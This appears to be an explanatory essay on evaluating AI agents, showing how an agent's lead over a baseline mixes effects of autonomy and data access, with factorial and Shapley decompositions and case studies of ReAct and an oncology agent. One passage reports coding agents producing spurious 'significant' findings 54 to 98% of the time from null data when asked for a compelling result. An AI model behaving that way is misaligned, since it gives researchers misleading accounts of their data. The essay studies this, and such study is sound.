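# Separating autonomy from data access when AI agents are compared with baselines

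## Agents, baselines and data access

An AI agent's score means little on its own, so evaluators nearly always compare it with the score of a baseline, which is a simpler system or a person doing the same task. Often the agent differs from its baseline in two ways. The agent controls its own steps, and it has access to information that the baseline does not. When the agent scores higher, either difference may be the reason.

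Suppose a hospital writes 100 questions that a ward doctor might ask about its patients, such as whether a woman's kidney function has got worse since March and whether she is still on the drug that might explain it. The hospital tests a chatbot, which is given only the questions, and an agent that can also query the hospital's records. The chatbot gets 20 right and the agent gets 80. The hospital credits the 60-point lead to "autonomous reasoning". That may be correct, but the chatbot had no access to the lab results and couldn't have deduced them by reasoning. If someone had pasted the patient's results under each question, the chatbot might have scored 75, or 25. The hospital didn't test this, so it doesn't know how much of the agent's lead came from access to the records.

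### What a model knows, and what retrieval adds

A language model learns from a very large body of text, and training stores what it learns in the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The parameters stay fixed after training. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists a client's files, a product catalogue and yesterday's news as examples of what they will lack. When a model answers from its parameters, without documents or search, the setting is called closed-book, a term that Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020) applied to question answering in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*. The term compares the model to a student taking an exam. *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (2022) also describes the open-book setting, in which the student may search an outside collection of texts.

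A model's closed-book accuracy depends almost entirely on the question. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, gave five commercial models 200 multiple-choice questions on widely known facts and 200 on details from news articles that appeared after the models' training, as far as the researchers could tell. Without search, the models got 98.5 to 99.5% of the first set right and 19 to 39% of the second. Even the lower scores partly reflect guessing, since a question's wording can hint at the answer, as when it asks which metal fell by a certain number of rupees per 10 grams. Models can also answer some questions from memory on tests meant for agents with tools. On four such tests, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that models with every tool removed got between 20.4 and 62.0% of questions right in at least one of four attempts. On new questions that depended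 on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, the closed-book figure fell below 2%.

Retrieval fills such gaps. In its simplest form, a program uses the question to search a corpus (a fixed collection of documents or records) and adds the best-matching passages to the model's prompt. The model then answers using both the question and the passages. This is fixed retrieval if the designer has set the search steps in advance. It gives the model more information but no control over which passages it receives.

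Reading alone can produce very large gains. In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked models for lists of facts, such as every song by one artist that received a certain award nomination in a span of years. They scored each list from 0 to 100 on both correctness and completeness. Then they repeated the questions with the right Wikipedia page in the prompt and the same formatting instructions and scoring. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 34.6 to 84.7. All nine models gained between 34 and 65 points, and their order changed. Gemma 4 31B scored 16.0 to GPT-5.4 mini's 27.0 without the page, but 80.5 to 75.8 with it. No model searched for or chose anything, since the researchers supplied exactly the right page every time. These gains are therefore near the top of what retrieval could achieve, because a real search engine also returns wrong pages.

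At the other extreme, *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a test of knowledge across academic disciplines, gave five frontier models web search with no limit on the number of turns, and their scores rose by only 1.50 to 5.17 points. Even that small rise includes whatever the models gained from steering their own searches. The effect of data access also depends on model size. *NanoKnow* (2026) tested a family of small models and found that a supplied passage raised accuracy for all of them, but by a smaller proportion as the models grew. An evaluator therefore can't subtract a standard allowance for data access from an agent's lead, and has to measure the effect on the task and model being evaluated.

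### What turns a model into an agent

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, choosing each action, such as a search or a tool call, and deciding when to stop. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide the loop into planning, acting and observing the outcome, and do not count a system without such a loop as an AI agent.

A system that loops is not necessarily an agent. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* separates agents from workflows, in which the model and its tools follow code paths that a developer wrote in advance. For retrieval, Tang and colleagues base the distinction on "who decides the control flow", and they count a loop written by the designer as the designer's decision. One system they describe retrieves passages, has the model write a step of reasoning, uses that text as the next search query, and repeats.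 This is still fixed retrieval, even though the model's words shape the searches, because the model cannot skip a search, turn to another source or change the procedure.

Autonomy is how much control the system has over what it looks up, in what order, and when it answers. The products that Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested effectively made one choice per question, whether to search, while a research agent may make a hundred choices about where to look next. A designer can also reduce an agent's autonomy, for instance by making it wait for a person's approval before it acts.

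The harness is the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory and the rules of the loop. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* uses "harness" only for the part that makes the agent run and calls the instructions and tools the scaffolding, whereas Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. The broad sense is more useful in a comparison because prompts and tools can change a score as easily as the loop can. As Anthropic points out, evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. The hospital's 80 right answers are the result of both, and of the records they drew on.

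### Varying one without the other

Data access is the task-relevant information, beyond the question itself, that a system can reach during a test. It excludes what the model learned in training, but that knowledge can substitute for access and so spoil the test. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) describes a precaution against this. The researchers were comparing how well different search agents gathered evidence, and they needed one fixed model to write the answers. They first ran two candidates on 3,869 questions without retrieval. DeepSeek matched the reference answer exactly on 36.65% of them and Qwen3-32B on 18.58%. They chose Qwen3-32B because with DeepSeek they could not have told whether a correct answer came from the evidence or from what the model already knew.

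With these definitions, a system can have autonomy, data access, both or neither.

| | No task data beyond the question | Task data within reach |
|---|---|---|
| **No control over its steps** | Neither: you ask a chatbot without search when the town library closes on Sunday, and it answers from memory. | Data only: you paste the library's opening hours under the question, and the chatbot reads off the answer. |
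| **Control over its steps** | Autonomy only: you type in a sudoku, and a model that can run code picks a method, checks the grid, tries another method and stops when the grid works. | Both: an assistant looks up the library's website, notices a link about holiday closures, opens it and then answers. |

The hospital compared the top left cell with the bottom right one and left the other two empty. (How the four scores combine into an effect of autonomy and an effect of data is a matter of simple arithmetic, which the next section sets out.)

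"Autonomy only" may seem an odd category, since people mostly build agents to access things outside the model. It barely exists under one textbook definition, in which an agent perceives its environment and acts on it. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from this definition and concludes that a model whose tools only perform computations is arguably not an agent. Defining an agent by its control over its own steps avoids this problem and keeps data access out of the definition of autonomy.

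The reverse case, where the data stay the same and only the autonomy changes, is common in statistics. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) discusses researchers who hand a dataset to a coding agent, a model that can read files and write and run code. With the same dataset, the researcher can dictate the whole analysis in advance or just ask for something interesting. A valid test fixed beforehand should give a "significant" result about 5% of the time when the data contain no real effect. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave four frontier agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding, the agents reported significant results 54 to 98% of the time. Because the freedom to choose did harm here, an evaluator should not assume that autonomy contributes positively to an agent's lead over a baseline. The agent may lead only because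 of its data access, while its control over its own steps lowers its score.

### Four kinds of access

"The baseline had the same data" can be true of one kind of information and false of another. Systems differ in at least four.

Documents are the simplest kind of data because a corpus of articles or reports doesn't change during the test. An evaluator can therefore list what the agent could have read and give a baseline the same documents.

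Systems query structured records, such as a hospital's tables of lab results, in a formal language, usually SQL. Often no single row contains the answer. To find how many patients on a ward had falling kidney function, a system must fetch many rows and count. A baseline that receives the rows as text must do the counting itself, whereas an agent can have the database do it.

The live web is much larger than any corpus, and it changes. Anthropic warns that the right answer to a research agent's task can change as the source pages change. If an evaluator runs the agent in March and the baseline in May, the two have had access to different data, even with the same search engine.

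Feedback from the task is easy to overlook as a source of data, because people rarely think of error messages as documents. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, such an agent typically edits its code until it compiles, reading the compiler's errors as it goes, and then revises it until any tests pass. A failed test gives the agent information about the answer that a model writing its program in one go never gets. Some frameworks treat feedback as a separate channel. *Words to World* (2026), a benchmark of interactive physical tasks, groups the tools in its harness by function, and separates those that fetch supporting material, such as clinical records, from those that show the current state and intermediate results.

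Giving an agent and a baseline equal data access is different from giving them the same tools, because a tool can supply data, computation or both. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes retrieval as a tool aimed mainly at a model's knowledge, while tools in general can also extend what the model is able to do. A calculator adds no data, because a question that asks for the product of two eleven-digit numbers already determines the answer. A search engine supplies both, as Wang and colleagues note, since it computes which documents resemble the query and then returns their contents. SQL can supply either, depending on the query. Asking for the square root of 16 is pure computation, while asking for the names in a table fetches data.

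Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built this distinction into a benchmark. One group of tasks tests whether the model can do a computation, and its hard versions involve numbers too large for mental arithmetic. Another tests whether the model knows a fact, and its hard versions ask about invented facts, such as the year of the "Accord of Velmorath", which no training text can contain. The benchmark also shows that a tool's name is a poor guide to what the tool supplies. One tool computes hashes, short codes that a formula derives from a piece of text, but Sun and colleagues class its hard tasks as knowledge because they use the researchers' own formulas, which models cannot have seen. A workable test is to count a tool as supplying computation if a person with unlimited time and paper could have worked out its output from the question alone,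 and as supplying data otherwise.

### What a baseline is for

Evaluators can compare a system with a baseline to decide which one to use or to find out why one did better. These purposes call for different baselines, and knowing which system to use does not establish why it did better.

Unequal data access is not a flaw when the goal is to choose a system. A hospital will not use a chatbot that cannot see its records if it can have an agent that does, and it should compare the two as they would actually run. Pathirage and Srijomkwan tested each vendor's model with that vendor's own search tool and said that they were comparing products, not models in isolation. The differences they measured are useful to a buyer, but they do not show whether the model or the search tool caused them.

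*Correction: the last sentence of the paragraph above is a drafting slip with no source behind it and should be deleted.*

To identify why an agent and a baseline perform differently, researchers need a baseline that differs from the agent in only one respect. Otherwise, several explanations could fit the result. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new language model, compared a smaller model that could search with a larger one that could not, and the smaller model did much better on short factual questions. The comparison suited the developers' aim of finding gaps in their training data. It is weak evidence that the smaller model was good at searching, because no system was given the same pages without having to search for them.

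Data access also matters when the baseline is a person. If a doctor, like the chatbot, answers the hospital's questions without seeing the patient's chart, a higher score from an agent that can read the chart does not show that the agent has better clinical judgement.

The cause also affects how much the hospital needs to spend. Agents tend to be slower and more expensive than simpler systems. Anthropic, which sells the models that many agents run on, advises developers to add complexity only when it demonstrably improves results, and says a single model call with retrieval and a few examples is usually enough for many applications. If access to the records accounts for most of the hospital's 60 points, a fixed query that pulls each patient's recent results into the prompt would do nearly as well for less money, but it would do much worse if most of the points come from the agent's choices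 about where to look.

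## How one score mixes the two effects

Once each cell of the table above has a score, we can subtract scores to see how much of an agent's lead is associated with its autonomy and how much with its data access. Y(a,d) is the expected score of a system with autonomy a and data access d, where each variable is 1 if the system has that feature and 0 if it doesn't. The expected score is the average over many runs, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Y(0,0) is the score of the chatbot that sees only the question, and Y(1,1) is the score of the agent with the records.

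The hospital tested only those two. Suppose a second hospital writes 100 questions, many on general medicine, and runs one model in all four ways. The chatbot gets only the question. The "data only" version also gets a fixed extract of the patient's recent results, which a program pastes in. The "autonomy only" version can draft, check and revise its answer in a loop, but it has no records. The full agent runs in the same loop and queries the records itself. The table gives invented numbers of correct answers.

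| | No records | Records |
|---|---|---|
| **No autonomy** | Y(0,0) = 40 | Y(0,1) = 65 |
| **Autonomy** | Y(1,0) = 42 | Y(1,1) = 72 |

An evaluator who ran only the chatbot and the full agent would see 40 and 72, and would report a lead of 32 points.

### Splitting the gap

One way to get from the chatbot to the agent is to add the records first and the autonomy afterwards:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)]

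32 = 25 + 7

The 25 is the data effect without autonomy, which is what the chatbot gains from the extract. The 7 is the autonomy effect with data, which is what the hospital gains by replacing the extract with an agent that looks up the data itself. The equation holds for any scores because Y(0,1) is added once and subtracted once. An evaluator who credits the whole 32 to autonomy therefore overstates the autonomy effect by 25, the size of the data effect, and asking more questions won't reduce that error.

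But the hospital could also add the autonomy first:

Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) = [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] + [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)]

32 = 2 + 30

This split attributes 2 points to autonomy and 30 to data. Both splits are correct, but they apply to different situations. The 7-point figure is useful to a hospital that already has the records and is deciding whether to pay for an agent, while the 2-point figure is useful to a clinic that has no records and wants to know whether a loop would still help.

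Social scientists have argued about this choice for decades. In 1973 the economists Blinder and Oaxaca published a way to split a wage gap between two groups into a part due to observable differences and a remainder, which they used to study discrimination. Naszodi (2021), in *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think*, writes out both orders and shows that the choice can reverse a finding. She used censuses from five countries to ask how much of the change in the share of couples with equal schooling came from shifts in people's preferences and how much from changes in the numbers of educated men and women. For Romania between 1977 and 1992, the effect of preferences was negative on its own but positive when the joint effect of both causes was added to it. The order made little difference for the United States and Portugal, so data from those countries alone would not have revealed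 the problem.

### The part that belongs to both

In the hospital's example the two answers for autonomy differ by 5 points, and so do the two answers for data. Those 5 points are the interaction:

Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) + Y(0,0) = 72 − 42 − 65 + 40 = 5

A positive interaction means that autonomy and data together add more than the sum of what each adds alone. Here the records help the agent more than they help the chatbot, perhaps because the agent can look up an older result when the recent ones don't settle the question. A negative interaction can mean that each partly replaces the other, or that the test is too easy. If the extract alone had produced 97 right answers, autonomy could have added at most 3. If the interaction is zero, the two orders give the same effects, so there is no need to choose between them.

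The evaluator can also report the interaction separately, giving 2 points to autonomy alone, 25 to data alone and 5 to the two jointly. Naszodi prefers this, following an earlier argument by Biewen, because it requires no assumption about which cause came first. She compares it to instant coffee, which needs both powder and water, so it would be odd to credit the pleasure of drinking it to whichever went in last.

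Definitions of the interaction differ by a factor of two, which can mislead anyone comparing results. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* (2021) defines it as the difference between two conditional effects (the effects of one factor with the other held fixed), which here is 7 − 2 = 5. *Causal inference from 2^k factorial designs using the potential outcomes model* (2012) defines every effect as the average of one half of the outcomes minus the average of the other half. For the interaction, this is the average of 72 and 40 minus the average of 42 and 65, or 56 − 53.5 = 2.5.

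The sign of the interaction can also depend on the scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guideline for medical researchers, notes that they can measure an effect as a difference or a ratio, and that each implies a different model of how two causes combine. Suppose the full agent had scored 68. Autonomy would then have raised the score from 40 to 42 without the records and from 65 to 68 with them. Its effect would be larger with the records in points (3 rather than 2) but smaller in percentages (4.6% rather than 5%). Points are the natural unit for a hospital that cares how many questions are answered correctly, but an evaluator who reports an interaction should still name the scale.

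### Sharing it out

The Shapley value is the usual way to split the difference in scores into one number for autonomy and one for data, with nothing left over. It averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors can be added. The method comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among the players.

| | Autonomy | Data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
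| **Data added first** | 7 | 25 | 32 |
| **Autonomy added first** | 2 | 30 | 32 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | 4.5 | 27.5 | 32 |

With two factors, this gives each one its effect alone plus half the interaction. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) lists four properties that no other method combines. The contributions add up to the total, and they don't depend on the order of the factors. A factor that never changes the outcome gets zero. The contributions also rescale when the outcome does, and add up when an analyst combines outcomes. For two factors, autonomy's contribution also equals its main effect in experimental design, which is the average score with autonomy minus the average score without it (57 − 52.5 = 4.5).

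Researchers already use the method on agents. *Who's the MVP?* (2025) describes a benchmark that swaps an agent's default modules, such as planning and reflection, for test versions in every combination, then computes a Shapley value for each module.

An average effect of 4.5 could come from effects of 7 and 2 or from effects of 20 and −11. A reader who sees only the average can't tell whether a factor helps a little in both settings or helps in one and does harm in the other. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (2026) raises this problem for wage-gap methods. The explained part of a gap can be positive with one group as the reference and negative with the other, and the Shapley value is the mean of the two.

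Equal weights are also a choice. *Regression-based causal inference with factorial experiments* treats general effects as weighted averages of the conditional ones, and a hospital can use weights other than one half each. If its records are always available, all the weight belongs on the 7, because the case without records never arises. Most people deciding whether to deploy an agent will be in this situation. The 4.5 is a fair way to divide credit, but it poorly predicts what they would gain.

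### When autonomy lowers the score

Autonomy can also lower a score. Suppose a law firm tests a model on 100 questions about its contracts (these scores are also invented). The chatbot gets 40 right. In a loop without the contracts, the model gets 35, because it revises some correct first answers into wrong ones. The chatbot gets 80 when the whole contract is included under each question. The full agent, which searches the contract by keyword, gets 70, because it sometimes stops at the first clause that fits and misses a later amendment.

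The firm's agent leads the chatbot by 30 points, nearly as much as the hospital's did. Yet autonomy lowers the score by 10 points with the contracts and by 5 without them, so its Shapley value is −7.5, while that of data is 37.5. A firm that tested only the chatbot and the agent would buy the agent and get 10 fewer right answers than if it had pasted the contracts into the chatbot. Expressing these results as shares of the lead would also be awkward, since data would account for 125% of it and autonomy for −25%. Audoly and colleagues warn that reading contributions as proportions can mislead when some may be negative.

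*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) built agents from five components (planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection) and tested all 32 combinations on 100 questions that require facts from several articles. Answers were scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer on a scale from 0 to 1. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, no combination without tools reached 0.1. The Shapley value was +0.177 for tool use and −0.029 for planning. Someone comparing only the full agent with the bare model would have seen a large gain and might easily have credited some of it to planning.

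The comparison is only approximate, because "planning" here was an instruction to break the task into sub-goals, which is only one aspect of autonomy. The harm was also small and uneven. When Liu added planning to tool use alone, the score over ten repetitions fell from 0.233 to 0.222, well within the noise. With a stronger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the extra components made almost no difference. So a component can have a negative average effect without harming every agent.

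### An agent with nothing to search

Of the four scores, Y(1,0) is the least well defined. The epidemiologist VanderWeele (2018) calls a hypothetical intervention well defined if setting the exposure to a given value determines each individual's outcome, or at least the probabilities of the possible outcomes. Taking away the data from an agent built to search does not meet that standard, because the evaluator could remove the search tool, keep the tool but empty the index, or fill the index with irrelevant documents, and the same model might behave quite differently in each case.

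An experiment in *LiveBrowseComp* shows how much the versions can differ. It used *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a set of 830 hard research questions with a fixed corpus of about 100,000 documents. Human annotators have marked the documents that support each answer. Without tools, six models got an average of 26.1% of questions right in at least one of four attempts. The researchers then restored the search tool but deleted every supporting document, so searches returned only irrelevant or misleading ones. The average fell to 6.2%, and all six models did worse than they had without tools.

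Two conditions could count as "an agent without data". If the evaluator removes the tools, a search agent has almost nothing left to decide, so the condition is effectively the same as the plain chatbot. If the evaluator keeps the search tool but removes the supporting documents, the condition measures how well the agent handles bad evidence, which is a different ability.

The choice directly affects the results. Suppose the second hospital had let its "autonomy only" version search other patients' records, and that version had scored 20 instead of 42. The interaction would rise from 5 to 27, and autonomy's Shapley value would fall from 4.5 to −6.5, even though the agent the hospital plans to use is unchanged and still scores 72.

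The data-first split stays at 25 plus 7 throughout because it doesn't use Y(1,0). That is a good practical reason to prefer it for search agents, since an evaluator can skip the doubtful cell and still learn what autonomy adds once the data are available. Without that cell, though, the evaluator can't measure the interaction. For tasks like the sudoku, where an agent has plenty to do without looking anything up, the cell makes sense and is worth running.

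### What goes into the prompt

The "data only" cell doesn't require an unusual agent, but someone must decide what the model gets to read, and a different choice produces a different baseline. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), researchers built a baseline for an agent that investigates the components of a neural network. The baseline receives experimental results all at once. To produce those results, the researchers selected ten of the agent's twenty prompts, ran every available tool on them, and for one kind of experiment drew ten comparison prompts at random.

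Where the data appear also matters. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested two search agents on about 25 questions that each model had earlier got wrong from memory. In one condition, they put the page with the answer at the top of the agent's first search results, with its title and a short preview. The agents often never opened it. In another, they put the decisive passage directly into the prompt. Accuracy was then 51.0 points higher for one agent and 22.4 points higher for the other than when the passage was uninformative. In both conditions, an evaluator could say that the agent had the answer. Even with the passage in the prompt, one agent kept searching until its budget ran out and gave no answer in 19 of 51 runs.

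The rest of the prompt also affects the score. In a larger test without search, Pagadala and colleagues gave models the same passages in the same order, with or without a confident statement of the model's own earlier wrong answer before them. Including the wrong answer lowered one model's score by 16.1 points. Length can also be a problem. When *BrowseComp-Plus* gave one model all the supporting documents, the model failed on 50 questions because the documents exceeded its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once.

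Adding data to a prompt also makes the prompt longer, so a change in score could come from the length. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, controlled for length when they tested whether a written plan helps customer-service agents. Their control was a text with the same number of words as the plan, made by shuffling the words of the company's policy. The plan scored 7.17 points higher than the shuffled text, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. The shuffled text scored 1.89 points higher than no added text, so there was no sign that extra words did harm. The second hospital could also pad the plain chatbot's prompt with as many shuffled words as the extract contains.

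### Reaching data and finding it

Two systems with the same corpus can retrieve very different documents from it. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six models on BrowseComp-Plus with the same loop, tools and search engine. In the notation above, d was 1 for all six. The weakest model retrieved 52.0% of the documents sufficient to give the answer and got 38.0% of the questions right. The strongest retrieved 78.7% and got 74.1% right, with fewer than half as many searches on a typical question.

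Finding the right item among those an agent can access depends partly on its autonomy, and is often the harder part of the task. The model gpt-4.1 answered 14.58% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly when it had to search with a keyword-based engine and 93.49% when it was given the supporting documents. *AtlasNav* (2026) traces where agents lose evidence on the same test. Some supporting documents never appear in the search results, the agent leaves others unopened, and in some that it opens it misses the decisive passage. When an agent obtained the complete evidence, its accuracy was above 90%.

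Liu and Zhu sorted wrong answers by whether the agent had retrieved a document sufficient to answer the question. For five of the six models, the agent hadn't done so in 51.6 to 64.1% of errors. In the rest, it had retrieved such a document but still answered incorrectly.

In causal analysis, the evidence an agent finds is a mediator, a step on the path from autonomy to the answer. It can also interact with autonomy, because a document may be more useful to a system that can follow up what it mentions. *Guide to Decomposition of Causal Effects Into Mediation, Interaction, and Direct Effects*, written for clinical researchers, notes that examining the two roles separately gives inaccurate estimates when one variable plays both. An evaluator might make a related mistake by trying to "control for data" and comparing the agent with a baseline only on questions where both read the same documents.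 This excludes whatever the agent gained by finding better documents, so it understates how useful autonomy is.

The second hospital's chatbot got a fixed extract, which the hospital could automate. The 7 points are what the agent adds to that search, including any benefit from choosing better records. If a nurse had instead picked out exactly the right results for each question and the chatbot had scored 85, the same subtraction would give autonomy 72 − 85 = −13. That would measure how far the agent falls short of a chatbot with perfect evidence. It wouldn't show that autonomy does harm, because nobody will be picking out results when the system is in use.

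### Scoring the whole system

A buyer may see no need to separate the two effects, because data access is part of the agent and the hospital will either buy the agent with its connection to the records or not buy it at all. The difficulties above seem to support scoring the agent as a whole, since one of the four cells is hard to define and the interaction belongs to neither component.

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) observe that people read a benchmark score as a fact about the model, the field's progress, or the agent that produced it. They consider only the last reading well defined. On one software engineering test, the same model scored 45.9% in one harness and 55.4% in another, so neither score measures the model alone. To study what causes such differences, they recommend that evaluators hold the harness fixed, or vary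 model and harness in a grid and report the interaction.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* that "LLM agent performance" covers more than one thing to measure. An evaluator first has to declare a candidate boundary, which defines what is being tested. The condition policy then sets which circumstances outside the boundary stay the same and which ones the evaluator varies on purpose. Any other systematic difference between runs confounds the comparison. Two agents may differ in model, prompts, tools and memory if the boundary encloses the whole agent. The score then supports a claim about the whole system, but not about any one part.

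By that rule, the 32-point lead is a valid result about two systems, which is enough for a hospital choosing between them. The claim that autonomous reasoning added 32 points is about one component, which the comparison never isolated. Zhu and colleagues are mainly concerned with people who credit a system's score to the underlying model, but crediting it to autonomy is the same error. To test the claim about autonomy, the hospital can give the chatbot the records and leave the agent intact.

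Even a fair comparison of whole systems may require giving both systems access to the same records. Zhu and colleagues want competing agent systems to share, among other things, the access policy, the rules on what each may reach. If a vendor sells a legal assistant together with its own library of court decisions, the library is part of the system being compared. A hospital's records, however, belong to the hospital, which could open them to either system.

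## Published comparisons in which the baseline had less information

Individual papers on AI agents can show that a baseline had less information than the agent, but not how common this is, just as a medical case report can establish that a drug has a certain side effect but not how many patients will get it. For each paper, a reader can work out what each side could see, which of the four scores from Y(0,0) to Y(1,1) the researchers measured, and what conclusions those scores support. Measuring how common the problem is would require drawing a random sample of agent papers and recording what every baseline could see. A large collection of cases would not replace that sample, because it would favour careful papers, since readers can spot a difference in access only where the methods section describes the baseline properly.

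### ReAct's four prompts

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes an early agent design, still used by researchers, in which a language model alternates between writing a thought, taking an action and reading the result. Two of the paper's tests relied on Wikipedia. HotpotQA asks questions that need facts from two or more passages, and FEVER asks whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or doesn't settle it. The model, PaLM-540B, started with only the question or claim. It could search for a page and read the first five sentences, look up the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer.

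The researchers made their baselines by deleting parts of the worked examples in ReAct's prompt. Removing the thoughts left an "act-only" prompt. Removing the actions and results left a chain-of-thought prompt, which has the model reason in writing from memory. Removing all three left a standard prompt with questions and answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for HotpotQA and then for FEVER.

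| | No Wikipedia | Wikipedia, through the model's own searches |
|---|---|---|
| **No written thoughts** | Standard: 28.7 / 57.1 | Act-only: 25.7 / 58.9 |
| **Written thoughts** | Chain-of-thought: 29.4 / 56.3 | ReAct: 27.4 / 60.9 |

This grid doesn't vary autonomy and data access separately. Its rows differ in whether the model writes out its reasoning. Its columns differ in both autonomy and data access, since a model that can search Wikipedia chooses its searches and reads the results.

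ReAct beat chain-of-thought by 4.6 points on FEVER and lost to it by 2.0 on HotpotQA. Both figures combine the value of Wikipedia with the effect of running a search. The comparison with act-only is cleaner because both systems had the same tool, chose their own searches and decided when to stop. ReAct led by 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on FEVER, which estimates what the written thoughts add once a model can search. These leads don't estimate the effect of autonomy, since both systems had it. The missing condition is Y(0,1), a chain-of-thought model with Wikipedia passages already in its prompt.

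Yao and colleagues described ReAct only as "competitive with" chain-of-thought on these two tasks and credited its better factual grounding to the external knowledge base. They also labelled 200 HotpotQA answers by hand, half of them correct. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors made up 47% of ReAct's failures and only 16% of chain-of-thought's, including cases where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. ReAct's 2-point loss on HotpotQA may therefore combine a gain from the data with a larger loss from the loop. Shares of failures can't prove this, but the missing condition would have tested it.

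The search tool was also much weaker than the best retrieval systems of the time, according to Yao and colleagues, who said they wanted to force the model to retrieve through explicit reasoning. A better search engine might have raised ReAct's score without changing its autonomy.

The methods also differed in how much computation they used. When the researchers sampled 21 chain-of-thought answers without access to Wikipedia and took the most common one, the model got 33.4% on HotpotQA, 6 points more than ReAct. Their best HotpotQA result, 35.1%, came from running ReAct first and using this vote if ReAct hadn't answered within seven steps.

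In another test, ALFWorld, ReAct and act-only had equal access to the task. ALFWorld is a text game in which the model does chores in a simulated house, such as finding a desk lamp and examining a piece of paper under it. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of the games and act-only 45%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the usual explanation for such results. It attributes performance on tasks like ALFWorld to how closely the worked examples in the prompt resemble the task being tested, and reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affected ReAct's performance.

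Worked examples also count as data access. Yao and colleagues gave the act-only baseline the same examples as ReAct, with the thoughts removed. Comparing an agent that has several examples similar to the task with a baseline that has none would again confound autonomy with data access, even if both can search the same documents.

### An oncology agent and GPT-4 alone

The gap was far larger in a medical comparison. Ferber, El Nahhas and colleagues (2025) built a cancer-care agent on GPT-4 and tested it on 20 fictional patients, most with gastrointestinal cancers (*Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*). They listed 109 statements that the answers should contain, such as a specific combination of drugs. The agent's answers covered 87.2% of them, compared with 30.3% for GPT-4 alone.

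The two systems used the same underlying model, but they had access to very different information.

| | Agent | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Written case description and questions** | Yes | Yes |
| **CT and MRI images** | Through a vision model and a tool that outlines tumours | No |
| **Tissue slides** | Through models that predict three genetic features | No |
| **OncoKB (a database of cancer mutations), PubMed and Google** | Yes | No |
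| **About 6,800 guidelines and other medical documents** | Relevant passages on every run | No |
| **Calculator** | Yes | No |

The last column has these entries for images and slides because the agent's main model received their contents only as tool output, and the baseline had no tools. The calculator was the only thing the baseline lacked that supplied pure computation.

Much of the score depended on the missing information. To recommend a treatment, a system had to recognise whether the disease was progressing and which mutations the tumour had. For one patient, the agent used a tool to outline the tumour on two scans from different dates, and the calculator to find that it had grown by a factor of 2.14. GPT-4 on its own had no scans to measure. Ferber and colleagues report that it sometimes replied that it couldn't solve the case and gave hypothetical answers, which seems reasonable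 without the scans. In other cases it drew false conclusions, for instance that the disease had progressed.

The paper concludes that adding oncology tools and search to a language model greatly improves its accuracy. The 57-point gap supports that claim for the system as a whole on these cases, but it doesn't show how much the agent's autonomy contributed, because the researchers measured only Y(0,0) and Y(1,1). *Precision oncology*, a review of language models and agents in the field, goes further and cites the study as the only direct evidence for truly autonomous agents that plan and carry out their own steps. The study is evidence that such a system can do well on these cases, but a system with less autonomy and the same information might have done as well.

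The agent was also only partly autonomous. It decided which tools to use and in what order, and it made 56 of the 64 tool calls that the cases required. But the researchers had it consult the guidelines on every run, with the model splitting the question into up to 12 smaller ones and a program fetching passages for each. This retrieval step was fixed, so some of the 57 points came from a component that the agent didn't control.

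The missing condition looks feasible, since 64 calls across 20 patients is about three each. A program could have run the relevant tools on every patient's files and pasted the results, with the guideline passages, into GPT-4's prompt. It would have needed a few rules for calls that depended on earlier ones. For one patient, the agent confirmed a suspected mutation from a tissue slide and then looked up treatments for it.

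Ferber and colleagues did run one comparison with equal access. They gave the same tools to two open-weight models, Llama-3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, with a slightly simplified prompt. Llama completed 39.1% of the required calls, Mixtral 7.8% and GPT-4 87.5%. An agent therefore needs some skill to benefit from its access. But a baseline wouldn't need that skill if a program made the calls for it, so these figures don't show that GPT-4's freedom to choose its calls improved the final answers.

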